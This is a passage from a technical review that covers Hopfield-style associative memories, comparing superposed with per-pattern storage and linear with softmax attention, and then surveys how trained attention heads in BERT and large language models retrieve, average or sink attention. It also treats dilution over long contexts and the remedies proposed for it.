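However, the success criterion is lenient. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a mean square of 0.09, so if noise and error use the same pixel scale, the noisy copy would pass without any retrieval. The higher figures therefore don't show that the network identified the right image. The failures at 10 images are more informative, because the update made the copy worse.

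## 2020 to 2026: whether the patterns are superposed or stored separately

The capacity results so far count the patterns a network can recall, regardless of where it stores them. The classical Hopfield network uses superposed storage, in which the same weights store many patterns at once. In separate storage, each pattern has its own weights or entries. Only separate storage has an identifiable part for each pattern, which matters for any attempt to count what a memory holds.

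### A hidden unit for each pattern

A power energy with $n = 3$ seems to need couplings that join three neurons at a time, but a biological synapse usually connects two cells. Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, showed that a second layer of neurons removes the need for such couplings. Their network has $d$ feature neurons, which hold the pattern during recall, and $N_h$ hidden units. Every feature neuron connects to every hidden unit, with no connections within a layer. The connection between feature neuron $i$ and hidden unit $\mu$ has weight $\xi_i^\mu$ in both directions, so the $d$ weights of each hidden unit are a copy of one stored pattern.

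Let $v_i$ and $h_\mu$ be the activities of the feature neurons and hidden units, and $g_i$ and $f_\mu$ their outputs. If the stored patterns are again the columns of a matrix $X$ and there is no outside input, the network follows

$$\tau_v\, \frac{dv}{dt} = Xf - v, \qquad \tau_h\, \frac{dh}{dt} = X^{\mathsf T} g - h .$$

Each activity decays towards zero unless outputs from the other layer sustain it. The constants $\tau_v$ and $\tau_h$ set how quickly the feature neurons and hidden units change. If the hidden units are much faster than the feature neurons, they settle almost at once at $h_\mu = \sum_i \xi_i^\mu g_i$, which is the overlap $m_\mu$ between the state and pattern $\mu$. Each hidden unit therefore measures how well the state matches its own pattern, and its output pushes the feature neurons towards that pattern.

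The choice of outputs determines which memory results. Krotov and Hopfield require the outputs of each layer to be the derivatives of a single function, $L_v$ for the feature neurons and $L_h$ for the hidden units. The energy of the whole network is then

$$E = \Big[\sum_i v_i g_i - L_v\Big] + \Big[\sum_\mu h_\mu f_\mu - L_h\Big] - \sum_{\mu,i} f_\mu\, \xi_i^\mu g_i .$$

Only the last term connects neurons, and it does so in pairs. When the hidden units have settled, this term cancels $\sum_\mu h_\mu f_\mu$. Two choices then recover the earlier energies:

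- With $L_v = \sum_i |v_i|$ and $L_h = \sum_\mu F(h_\mu)$, the feature outputs are signs and the first bracket vanishes. What remains is $-\sum_\mu F(m_\mu)$, the dense energy of 2016.
- With $L_v = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i v_i^2$ and $L_h = \ln\sum_\mu e^{h_\mu}$, the hidden outputs are the softmax of the overlaps. The energy becomes $\frac{1}{2}\|v\|^2 - \ln\sum_\mu e^{\xi^\mu \cdot v}$, the softmax energy at $\beta = 1$ up to a constant.

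In the softmax case, the feature neurons follow $\tau_v\, dv/dt = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(X^{\mathsf T}v) - v$. One time step of length $\tau_v$ replaces $v$ with $X\,\mathrm{softmax}(X^{\mathsf T}v)$, which is the update rule of Ramsauer and colleagues and hence the attention formula. Unlike their derivation, this one doesn't take the logarithm of the exponential energy, a step Krotov and Hopfield call heuristic.

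The hidden units change the meaning of the capacity figures. Krotov and Hopfield point out that these figures give the largest number of patterns for a given $d$ "assuming no limits on the number of hidden neurons". Since each pattern takes up a hidden unit, the number that a power-law network can store is of order

$$\min(d^{\,n-1},\, N_h) .$$

They attribute the larger capacity to the larger number of connections, each of which holds no more information than in the classical network. With 100 feature neurons and the exponential interaction function, storing the maximum of $2^{50}$ patterns requires about $10^{15}$ hidden units. Capacity grows exponentially with the number of feature neurons, but at most linearly with the total number of neurons.

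The capacity figures still matter in some applications where hidden units are plentiful and $d$ is small. Krotov and Hopfield mention a system for classifying immune repertoires that matches 32-dimensional vectors against well over 10,000 stored sequences. A classical network with 32 neurons could store only four or five patterns.

In *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons*, Ota and Taki (2026) used the two-layer network to study what determines how the number of patterns scales with $d$. They found that the hidden layer's function sets the scale, while the feature layer's function affects whether recall is stable under a given amount of crosstalk. Their analysis assigns one hidden unit to each pattern, so setting the load to a multiple of $d^{n-1}$ also sets the size of the hidden layer.

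### The same energy as a sum of couplings

A power energy can also do without hidden units. For $n = 3$ and neurons with values $\pm 1$, multiplying out the cube gives

$$m_\mu^3 = 6\sum_{i<j<k} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu \xi_k^\mu\, s_i s_j s_k + (3d-2)\sum_i \xi_i^\mu s_i ,$$

since $s_i^2 = 1$ simplifies every term in which a neuron appears more than once. Adding up the patterns first leaves one number for each triple of neurons, $J_{ijk} = \sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu \xi_k^\mu$, and one for each single neuron, $J_i = \sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu$. These sums determine the energy exactly. A new pattern changes their values but adds no further numbers to the store.

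The 2016 XOR network, which stores four patterns in three neurons, is an extreme case. The product of the three signs is −1 in every stored pattern, so $J_{123} = -4$. The three single-neuron sums are zero, so the energy reduces to $24\,s_1 s_2 s_3$. One coupling stores all four patterns, whereas the two-layer version uses four hidden units and 12 weights. Both versions assign the same energy to every state, so under the same update rule they have the same fixed points and basins of attraction.

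The next table compares the sizes of the two stores for 100 neurons. The pattern counts for the powers allow 0.5 per cent of neurons to be unstable, while the count for the exponential is the limit for undamaged patterns.

| Interaction function | Patterns | Weights, with a hidden unit per pattern | Couplings, with all patterns superposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 15 | 1,500 | 4,950 |
| $x^3$ | 502 | 50,200 | 161,800 |
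| $x^4$ | about 10,000 | about 1 million | about 3.9 million |
| $e^x$ | about $10^{15}$ | about $10^{17}$ | about $10^{30}$ |

When the interaction function is a power $x^n$, superposed and separate storage need a similar number of parameters at capacity. The number of couplings in superposed storage grows as $d^n$. Separate storage uses $d^{n-1}$ hidden units with $d$ weights each, so its number of weights also grows as $d^n$. The capacity law is therefore the same for both and can't be used to tell which one a network uses.

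Multiplying out the exponential, by contrast, gives a coupling for every subset of the neurons, or $2^{100}$ for 100 neurons, so superposing the patterns exactly is infeasible. *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features* (Hoover, Chau and colleagues, 2024) identifies the power energies as the exception among dense associative memories, most of which are formulated with a separate set of weights for each pattern.

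### Bits per coupling

A pattern of 100 random signs carries 100 bits, so the number of weights in the table is also the number of bits stored. Dividing it by the number of couplings gives 0.30 bits per coupling for $n = 2$ and 0.31 for $n = 3$. In the limit of large $d$, the capacity formulas give 0.30 for both. (These figures, like the others in this comparison, are arithmetic from published capacities.)

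The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the result depends on $n$, on the treatment of self-couplings and on the criterion for recall. Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025), in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, analyzed networks in which no neuron appears more than once in a coupling. Their formula implies $n/6.63$ bits per coupling at the 0.5 per cent threshold. Ota and Taki put the load at which recall fails completely at $0.138d$ patterns for $n = 2$ and $0.0132d^3$ for $n = 4$, and Mimura and colleagues found the limit for $n = 3$.

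| $n$ | 0.5% of neurons unstable | Same, without self-couplings | Load where recall fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The last column overstates the information in the recalled patterns because they contain errors at that load. At $n = 3$, about 8 per cent of the neurons are wrong. Correcting for these errors lowers the three values to 0.24, 0.30 and 0.24. By any of these measures, the bits per coupling change by no more than about a factor of two, while the number of patterns stored in 100 neurons rises from 15 to about 10,000. Nearly all of the gain in capacity therefore comes from having more couplings.

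A coupling also takes more memory than a hidden unit's weight. The weight is a single sign, which takes one bit. The coupling is a sum over $N$ patterns, which can take $N+1$ values and so needs $\log_2(N+1)$ bits, as Bhattacharjee and Martin note. For the 502 patterns at $n = 3$, the couplings need about 1.5 million bits, compared with 50,200 for a plain list of the patterns. Bhattacharjee and Martin found that keeping only the sign of each coupling reduces the capacity only to $2/\pi$ of its original value. Even so, the network would need about five bits of memory for every bit it stores. Superposing random patterns therefore does not compress them, but it keeps the store at a fixed size and lets the network learn a new pattern without adding parts.

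The two versions also respond differently to damage. According to Bhattacharjee and Martin, deleting a random tenth of the couplings lowers the capacity by a tenth, so a network well below capacity would keep all its patterns. Deleting a tenth of the hidden units erases a tenth of the patterns completely and slightly reduces the crosstalk on the rest. Damaging a network in these ways could therefore show how it stores its patterns, which measuring its capacity could not.

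### Softmax attention and linear attention

Softmax attention stores its keys separately. Each new token in the context window adds one key and one value to the store and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. In terms of the two-layer network, each token adds a hidden unit whose incoming weights are the key and whose outgoing weights are the value. The number of entries equals the number of tokens by construction, and the capacity estimates describe how well a query can pick out one of them. (Whether separate entries amount to distinct contents also depends on what counts as a content, for which philosophers have proposed criteria.)

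Linear attention removes the softmax or replaces it with a simpler function, and this makes superposition possible. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, started from attention without the softmax, in which each value has its key's dot product with the query as its weight:

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^{N} v_\mu\,(k_\mu \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_{\mu=1}^{N} v_\mu k_\mu^{\mathsf T}\Big)\, q = Wq .$$

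The sum in brackets does not depend on the query, so the network can update the matrix $W$ as each token arrives, then discard that token's key and value. Schlag and colleagues show that this matches a design from the early 1990s in which one network writes the weights of another. If every value equals its key, $W$ is the classical Hopfield coupling matrix, apart from the diagonal.

For keys and values with 64 dimensions, $W$ has 4,096 entries regardless of the text's length. Softmax attention stores 128 numbers per token, so it stores more than $W$ does beyond 32 tokens and reaches 12.8 million numbers at 100,000 tokens.

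Linear attention has crosstalk because it superposes all its values in a state of fixed size. A query equal to the first key retrieves the first value plus a contribution from every other value whose key overlaps with it. Retrieving every value exactly requires all the keys to be orthogonal, and at most $d$ keys of dimension $d$ can be. Schlag and colleagues conclude that a linear transformer may be over capacity once the text is longer than $d$ tokens. With random keys, errors appear much sooner. The crosstalk from $N$ random keys is about $\sqrt{(N-1)/d}$ times the size of the signal, so for $d = 64$ it is a third of the signal at 8 tokens and as large as the signal at 65. With 1,800 keys of this dimension, softmax attention still gives the matching key half the weight.

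Schlag and colleagues propose a different way of writing to the matrix, based on the delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960. Before storing a new pair, the network retrieves the value $\bar v = Wk$ that the matrix currently returns for the key. It then adds only a correction:

$$W \leftarrow W + b\,(v - \bar v)\,k^{\mathsf T},$$

where the network computes the writing strength $b$, between 0 and 1, from the token. If $b = 1$ and the key has length 1, the matrix returns the new value exactly.

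The correction can disturb older entries. Suppose the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have the values 1 and −1. Adding both pairs gives $W = (0.4, -0.8)$, which returns 0.4 and −0.4. The delta rule gives $W = (0.04, -1.28)$, which returns the correct −1 for the second key but only 0.04 for the first. The matrix $(1, -2)$ would return both values correctly, and repeated corrections would approach it, but the network processes each token only once. The rule is most useful when a later token is meant to replace what an earlier one stored. It doesn't remove the limit, because a $64 \times 64$ matrix can match arbitrary values to at most 64 keys.

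A linear transformer can raise the limit by first mapping each key $k$ and query $q$ to longer vectors $\phi(k)$ and $\phi(q)$. If $\phi(k)$ lists all the products of two components of $k$, suitably scaled, then $\phi(k)\cdot\phi(q) = (k \cdot q)^2$. When values equal keys, weighting each value by this square gives the update of the $n = 3$ network in its superposed form. If keys and values have 64 dimensions, $\phi(k)$ has 2,080 components and the matrix has 133,120 entries, as many numbers as softmax attention stores for 1,040 tokens. Higher powers need longer vectors, and no finite vector reproduces the exponential exactly.

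### Approximating the exponential with random features

Hoover and colleagues used an approximation instead, for energies in which each pattern contributes a bell-shaped bump. The method draws $Y$ random vectors $\omega$ with independent normal components and computes the cosine and sine of $\omega \cdot x$ for each one. For two points $x$ and $x'$,

$$\cos(\omega \cdot x)\cos(\omega \cdot x') + \sin(\omega \cdot x)\sin(\omega \cdot x') = \cos\big(\omega \cdot (x - x')\big),$$

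and the average of the right-hand side over all $\omega$ is $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$. An average over $Y$ random vectors comes close to it. A list of these cosines and sines, divided by $\sqrt{Y}$, therefore serves as $\phi(x)$. The network adds up the lists of all the patterns in a single vector $T = \sum_\mu \phi(\xi^\mu)$ and computes the energy from $\phi(x) \cdot T$. It no longer needs the patterns themselves, and the cost of an update doesn't depend on their number. As Krotov and colleagues explain, a computer can regenerate the random vectors from their seeds instead of storing them.

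In one test, Hoover and colleagues stored 20 color images of $64 \times 64$ pixels, hid the lower 40 per cent of each, and ran the network to a fixed point. The results closely matched those of the ordinary network. The network stored the images in 200,000 numbers, about 20 per cent fewer than the 245,760 in the images themselves. Hoover and colleagues say further compression is possible with a smaller $\beta$, less damage to the cues, or a higher tolerance for errors.

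The saving is small because the approximation has crosstalk of its own. To keep the error for any pair of points below $\varepsilon$, the number of features $Y$ must be of order $d/\varepsilon^2$, but the energy adds up such errors from all $N$ patterns. A distant pattern should contribute almost nothing to the slope of the energy, but with random features it contributes a small random amount in each of the $d$ directions. By a rough calculation, the combined error for random patterns far apart is $\sqrt{\beta N d/(2Y)}$, while the steepest slope around a stored pattern is $\sqrt{\beta/e}$. The valley around the pattern therefore survives only if $Y$ is larger than about $1.4\,Nd$, which is more than the $Nd$ numbers in the patterns themselves. Badly damaged cues need many more features because they start far from the pattern, where the slope is much weaker.

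A store of fixed size therefore can't keep the exponential capacity. It can take in any number of patterns, but each one adds crosstalk, as in the classical network.

### Hidden units shared between patterns

The networks above either give each pattern its own hidden unit or have no hidden units. Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026), in *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, kept the two-layer network but let patterns share its hidden units. Each hidden unit is on if its activity exceeds a threshold and off otherwise, so several can be on together. The feature neurons then settle at the sum of the active units' weight vectors. Kafraj and colleagues treat these vectors as basic components.

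If the components are random and there are many more feature neurons than hidden units, the components are nearly orthogonal. After suitable scaling, the overlap of a component with the sum is close to 1 if its unit is on and close to 0 if it is off, so a threshold of one half leaves every unit unchanged. Nearly every combination of active units is therefore a fixed point, and $N_h$ hidden units give about $2^{N_h}$ of them. For a typical combination, crosstalk between components is of order $\sqrt{N_h/d}$ and must stay below one half. Adding up the worst-case crosstalk suggests that $d$ must exceed about $0.6\,N_h^2$ for all combinations to be stable at once.

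A user cannot choose these $2^{N_h}$ states freely. With 50 hidden units and 784 feature neurons, the network has 39,200 weights, too few to specify $2^{50}$ unrelated patterns. Every stable state is a combination of the same 50 components, so the network can only store patterns that such combinations approximate well.

Images of digits share enough structure for this to work. Kafraj and colleagues trained a network of that size on the 60,000 MNIST images, adjusting the weights so that the recalled version of each image resembled the original. The images led to 57,913 distinct stable states, even though the network had fewer weights than there were images.

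Recall is only approximate. To measure how much content survives, Kafraj and colleagues trained image classifiers on recalled versions of the training images and tested them on recalled versions of new ones. For MNIST, accuracy was 98 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for original images. For CIFAR-10 photographs, stored in a network with 500 hidden units, it was 56 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the originals. Recall lost image detail even though the 50,000 photographs had led to 49,982 distinct stable states.

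When given an image it has never stored, the network can also settle into a distinct stable state for that image. Kafraj and colleagues regard this as generalization. Two new images of the digit 6 led to two different states, each preserving features of its cue. But a stable state is then no longer evidence that the network stored a particular pattern. A network with 50 hidden units can have up to $10^{15}$ such states, and their number does not depend on whether the training set had 60,000 images or 600.

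## 2020 to 2026: what trained attention heads do

The capacity results show how many patterns an attention head could recall with suitable keys and queries. In a real transformer, training determines the keys and queries, so researchers have to measure trained heads to find out whether they recall single patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues first tested this in the paper that presented the equivalence. They examined BERT, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in words hidden from a text. Its base version has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and every position can attend to every other.

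### Four classes of head in BERT

Ramsauer and colleagues measured $k$, the fewest softmax weights needed to reach a total of 0.90, for each head and token. $k$ is 1 when one key has nearly all the weight and about $0.9N$ when all $N$ keys have equal weight. They sorted the heads into four classes by their median $k$, treating global averages and single patterns as the two extremes of metastable states.

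| Class | Median $k$ | With 512 tokens | Interpretation | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | above $N/2$ | more than 256 | Global average or very large metastable state | First layer |
| II | $N/8$ to $N/2$ | 65 to 256 | Large metastable state | Layers 3 to 5 |
| III | $N/32$ to $N/8$ | 17 to 64 | Medium metastable state | Layers 10 to 12 |
| IV | up to $N/32$ | 1 to 16 | Small metastable state or single pattern | Layers 6 to 8 |

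A head in class IV, the sharpest class, can still average over 16 tokens, so it does not necessarily retrieve a single pattern. The class boundaries also rise with the length of the text, so a head that averaged 31,000 tokens in a context window of a million would still belong to class IV.

A small $k$ doesn't show that there is a fixed point near a key either, because it describes only one update. By the earlier estimates for random keys with 64 dimensions, as in BERT's heads, a query equal to one of 180 keys gives that key 91 per cent of the weight, so $k$ is 1. But with more than about 130 keys, there is no fixed point near the matching key.

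Ramsauer and colleagues then tested whether the heads' choice of tokens mattered. They set $\beta$ to zero in one layer at a time, which gives every token the same weight, and measured how well BERT still predicted hidden words in about 500 sequences. The change made almost no difference in the first layer and worsened predictions most in the last layers.

Ramsauer and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT with a different kind of head in its first layer. For each position in the text, the head weights all positions by the height of a bell curve with a learned center and width, so the weights are the same for every text. At the size of the base model, such a head needs 1,024 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the query and key matrices it replaces. They report no substantial loss of performance, but support this with learning curves and give no scores on later tasks.

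Neither replacement compares a query with a key, so recall by content seems to contribute little in BERT's first layer. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, had already found heads there that typically put at most 10 per cent of their weight on any one word. Heads in the last layers also average, usually over dozens of tokens, but giving those tokens equal weights does not work as a substitute, so it matters which tokens enter the average.

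Ramsauer and colleagues also tracked the classes while training the smaller BERT. For about the first 9,000 updates, the heads averaged broadly. Then the model's error dropped sharply, and most heads switched to classes II and IV. The heads in the last layers later moved towards class III, while those in class IV hardly changed during the rest of the 1.45 million updates.

The softmax may explain this early commitment. The training signal that reaches the query and key matrices depends on how much the attention weights change when the scores change. For two keys with weights $p$ and $1-p$, this change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the weights are equal and 0.01 when one key has 99 per cent of the weight. A head that has become sharp therefore receives little training signal. Ramsauer and colleagues ask whether the switch to class IV helps the model or is an artefact that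 could even harm it.

### Sharp heads that do nothing

Some of the sharp heads in BERT's middle layers probably retrieve nothing. BERT's input is normally two passages, each followed by a special separator token. Clark and colleagues ran the base model on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. Equal weights would have given the separators about 1/64 of the attention. A head that puts 90 per cent of its weight on two separators has a $k$ of 1 or 2 and falls into class IV, which is common in layers 6 to 8. The two studies used texts of different lengths and did not compare individual heads, so the overlap in layers only makes this explanation plausible.

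Clark and colleagues concluded that attention to a separator probably acts as a "no-op", a way for a head to contribute nothing when its function does not apply. They reasoned that if separators collected information about the passage for other heads to use, they would attend broadly to the passage, but over 90 per cent of their attention went to themselves and each other. From layer 5 upwards, changing the attention weight on a separator also had very little effect on BERT's output.

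For example, when the current word is the direct object of a verb, one head in layer 8 gives that verb the most weight in 87 per cent of cases. For words other than nouns, it mostly attends to a separator. The head therefore selects a single relevant token for some words and does nothing for others, and $k$ can be small in both cases.

In models that generate text, the first token often takes over this role, and researchers call it an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces the sink to the rule that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. All later positions can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself, so it is a convenient place to put unneeded attention weight.

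According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token's value vector is close to zero. If $w_0$ is its weight, the head's output is approximately

$$\sum_{\mu \geq 1} w_\mu v_\mu = (1-w_0)\sum_{\mu \geq 1} \frac{w_\mu}{1-w_0}\, v_\mu .$$

The sum on the right is the output the head would have without the sink, so the first token's weight only scales that output down. At $w_0 = 0.95$, the head adds just 5 per cent of what it would otherwise add, although the same weights in a Hopfield update on the keys would give nearly perfect recall of a single stored pattern.

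Experiments that remove heads support this interpretation. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the heads with the most weight on the first token consistently has the least effect. Sinks may still be useful, since *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* suggests that they slow over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens increasingly alike.

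*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes an experiment that added a learned term to the softmax to take unneeded attention weight in place of the first token. The term absorbed most of the sink's weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the term out of the final model.

A better measure of sharpness would account for the size of the value vectors. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, describes a correction that multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, and reports that this reduces the apparent attention to special tokens. Computing $k$ from the corrected weights would distinguish many idle heads from those that pass on the content of one token.

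### Heads that copy from the context

The clearest evidence for retrieval comes from heads that copy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answers. At each token of the model's answer, they counted a hit for a head if the token it gave the most attention weight was in the needle and matched the token being written. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copied this way, averaged over about 600 tests with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

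Wu and colleagues call heads that score above 0.1 retrieval heads. In models from four families, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored that high, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 per cent of the total, lowered every model's needle-test score to below 50 per cent, while disabling random other heads lowered it much less. Disabling retrieval heads also made answers substantially worse on questions about recent news articles, which the models could not answer from training.

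Wu and colleagues also examined the failures. When they disabled some of the strongest heads, the model's answer might include the sandwich from the needle but omit the park. When the answer was entirely made up, the retrieval heads had mostly attended to the first token. The same heads can therefore select a relevant token for one query and attend mostly to the sink for another.

Retrieval heads resemble single-pattern retrieval more than any other heads do, but a high score does not mean that one key dominates. A head scores a hit whenever the correct token has the largest weight, even if that weight is only 3 per cent and the output comes almost entirely from other tokens. *DySCO* (2026) describes retrieval heads as concentrating their attention on an earlier copy of the token being written, which is a stronger claim than the score supports. The experiments with disabled heads do show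 that the selection affects the model's answers, whatever the exact weights.

The score may also miss some retrieval. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that the score counts only literal copying, so a head that finds a relevant passage for the model to paraphrase can score zero. The share of heads that retrieve by content may therefore be higher than 3 to 6 per cent. Most of the rest attend locally, according to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), which calls them "streaming" heads. A head that selects tokens mainly because they are nearby is not recalling by content, even if it puts most of its weight on only one or two tokens.

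### Dilution in long contexts

Even a head that finds the right token in a short text may lose it in a long one. Suppose one key's overlap with the query exceeds those of all the others by $g$, and the others are equal. Its weight is then at least 0.90 if

$$\frac{e^{\beta g}}{e^{\beta g} + N - 1} \geq 0.9, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \beta g \geq \ln\big(9(N-1)\big) .$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of keys adds 2.3 to the required lead.

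| Number of keys | Lead $\beta g$ needed for 90% of the weight | Weight on the best key at a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 2% |

When a head scores one pattern above the others by a fixed margin, it shifts from retrieving that pattern to averaging nearly all of them as the text grows, because the small weights on the other patterns add up, as in the capacity estimates.

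*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves a general version of this result. If all scores stay within a fixed range of width $B$, no softmax weight in a text of $N$ tokens can exceed $e^B/N$, so the weights become almost as spread out as equal weights when the text is long enough. The length needed depends heavily on $B$. For $B = 10$, the limit at a million tokens is about 2 per cent, but for $B = 20$, $e^B$ is about 485 million and the limit has no effect at that length. The theorem alone therefore can't show that dilution is a problem in the context windows that models use.

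In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained BlockSearch, a model with 600 million parameters, to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. In layer 19, where the model begins to settle on its answer, they split the attention output into the part from the correct document and the part from the others. The table gives the length of the first part as a share of that of the whole output. The last column is for a conventional search system, built from the same base model, that compares one vector per document with the question.

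| Documents | Share from the correct document | BlockSearch correct | Conventional search correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The length of layer 19's whole output vector fell by only 36 per cent, but other documents now supplied almost all of its content.

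Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dilution, but the number of documents can explain only part of it. Having 20 times as many equally strong competing documents would reduce the correct document's contribution relative to theirs by a factor of about 20, but the measured factor is about 350. The larger collections also contain documents that are harder to distinguish from the correct one. The full collection has 24 deliberately similar documents for each question, while the smallest consists mostly of answers to other questions. Conventional search has no softmax over the documents to dilute, yet its accuracy falls too, from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent. The evidence for a problem specific to attention is the gap between that 20.2 per cent and attention's 0.2 per cent.

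Another of their results is weak evidence of dilution for the same reason. The score of Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model they tested without further training, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 per cent on this task, hardly more than that of conventional search.

The correct document also ranks first less often as the number of documents grows. At 500 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranks it first for 98 per cent of questions, but at 10,000 documents this happens for only 8 per cent. (A results table in the same paper contradicts this drop, giving values close to 100 per cent for the same measure at every size.) The ranking matters because sharper weights help only if the correct key has the highest score.

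### Remedies

One remedy is to make $\beta$ grow with the length of the text. Scalable-Softmax, which Ken Nakanishi proposed in 2025, multiplies every score by $s \ln N$, where $s$ is a parameter. The weight on the best key becomes approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - s\beta g}},$$

which no longer falls with $N$ as long as $s\beta g$ is greater than 1. With $s = 1$, keeping 90 per cent of the weight takes an original lead of 1.3 at a thousand keys and 1.2 at a million. *SharpDraft* (2026) describes a related proposal by Veličković and colleagues, which adjusts the temperature when the model runs, according to how spread out the weights are. *SharpDraft* itself derives a scaling that also takes account of changes in the lead of the best keys, with the aim of keeping their combined weight at a reference level.

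Gollapudi and colleagues compared Scalable-Softmax with two other changes to BlockSearch. The first, a learned sink, adds a constant to the denominator of the softmax. The second, routing, uses the attention scores in layer 16 to choose 256 documents and excludes the rest from later layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions, each with its largest collection of documents.

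| | MS MARCO, 10,000 documents | HotpotQA, 10,000 documents | Natural Questions, 8,607 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Learned sink | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| Routing | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| Scalable-Softmax and routing | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Conventional search | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different values for some of these, such as 17.8 for Scalable-Softmax on MS MARCO.) The sink can reduce the output of a head with no match, but it doesn't increase the correct document's weight. The other two changes eliminate most of the difference from conventional search, which is good evidence that dilution caused much of it.

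However, they do not restore single-pattern retrieval. With Scalable-Softmax, the correct document's share of the attention weight in layer 19 rose from 0.0018 to 0.019 at 10,000 documents. BlockSearch then answered about one question in six correctly, even though the correct document typically had only about 2 per cent of the weight. That is a summary figure, so the weight may have been much larger for some questions, but a model may also be able to use a signal that makes up a small part of a head's output.

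Sparse weights address dilution more directly. With sparsemax, a lead of 1 is enough for exact retrieval however long the text is. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* shows that for the family of functions that includes sparsemax, the number of keys with nonzero weight limits how far the weights can spread. This helps only if that number stays small. Keeping just the highest-scoring keys has a similar effect, but *DashAttention* (2026) points out that some systems choose these keys by averaging softmax weights over several heads, which reintroduces dilution into the selection.

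The capacity estimates suggest wider heads as another remedy, because the number of random keys that softmax can handle grows roughly as $e^{\sqrt{d}}$, where $d$ is the head dimension. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of the same size and found that those with fewer, wider heads were better at retrieval from long texts. This result agrees with the theory but does not confirm its explanation, because changes in the attention weights alone did not seem to account for the gain. With wider heads, other parts of the model also adapted better during training on long texts.

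### Whether an average is a retrieved pattern

Ramsauer and colleagues present the BERT classes as agreeing with their theory, whose three kinds of fixed point include averages as well as single patterns. The agreement is weak evidence for the theory because the four classes cover every possible value of $k$, so any softmax head, even one with random weights, would fall into one of them. The measurements show how common each degree of sharpness is in BERT, but they could not have contradicted the theory.

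The theory also makes the stronger claim that the patterns averaged in a metastable state are similar to each other and well separated from the rest. Counting weights can't test this. Suppose the keys are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, as in the earlier example, with $\beta = 8$ and a query at $(0.7, 0.7)$. The first two keys each get half the weight, so $k$ is 2, but they are at right angles to each other. Their average is not a stable state, and further updates move the state to one of the two keys. Similarly, a head that spreads its weight over 40 tokens might be averaging 40 similar keys, or 40 unrelated ones that match the query equally well.

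"Retrieval" is also an odd word for these averages. In the classical network, a state that mixes several stored patterns is an error, like the majority vote of three patterns in the six-neuron example. In BERT's last layers, the averages are useful, and making their weights equal harms the model. "Content-dependent averaging" describes these heads without implying that they recover a stored item. The term does not fit the first layer, where weights based on position alone work nearly as well, or the sinks, whose weight has almost no effect on the output.

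The case for calling attention memory retrieval is strongest for the copying heads. These heads are few, but models depend on them to find facts in a text, so the memory interpretation still matters. For the other heads, evidence of metastable states would have to come from their actual keys and queries. One could repeat the update from each query until the state settles, then check whether the settled state is close to the head's original output and whether the keys that share the attention weight are similar.

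## 2021 to 2026: what the equivalence leaves out of a transformer

The 2020 proof covers one update of one attention operation whose values are linear functions of its keys. A transformer layer has several heads with free value matrices, and a model stacks many such layers with other operations in between. The theorems about recall apply to these layers only to the extent that they meet the proof's assumptions.

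### Values that differ from keys

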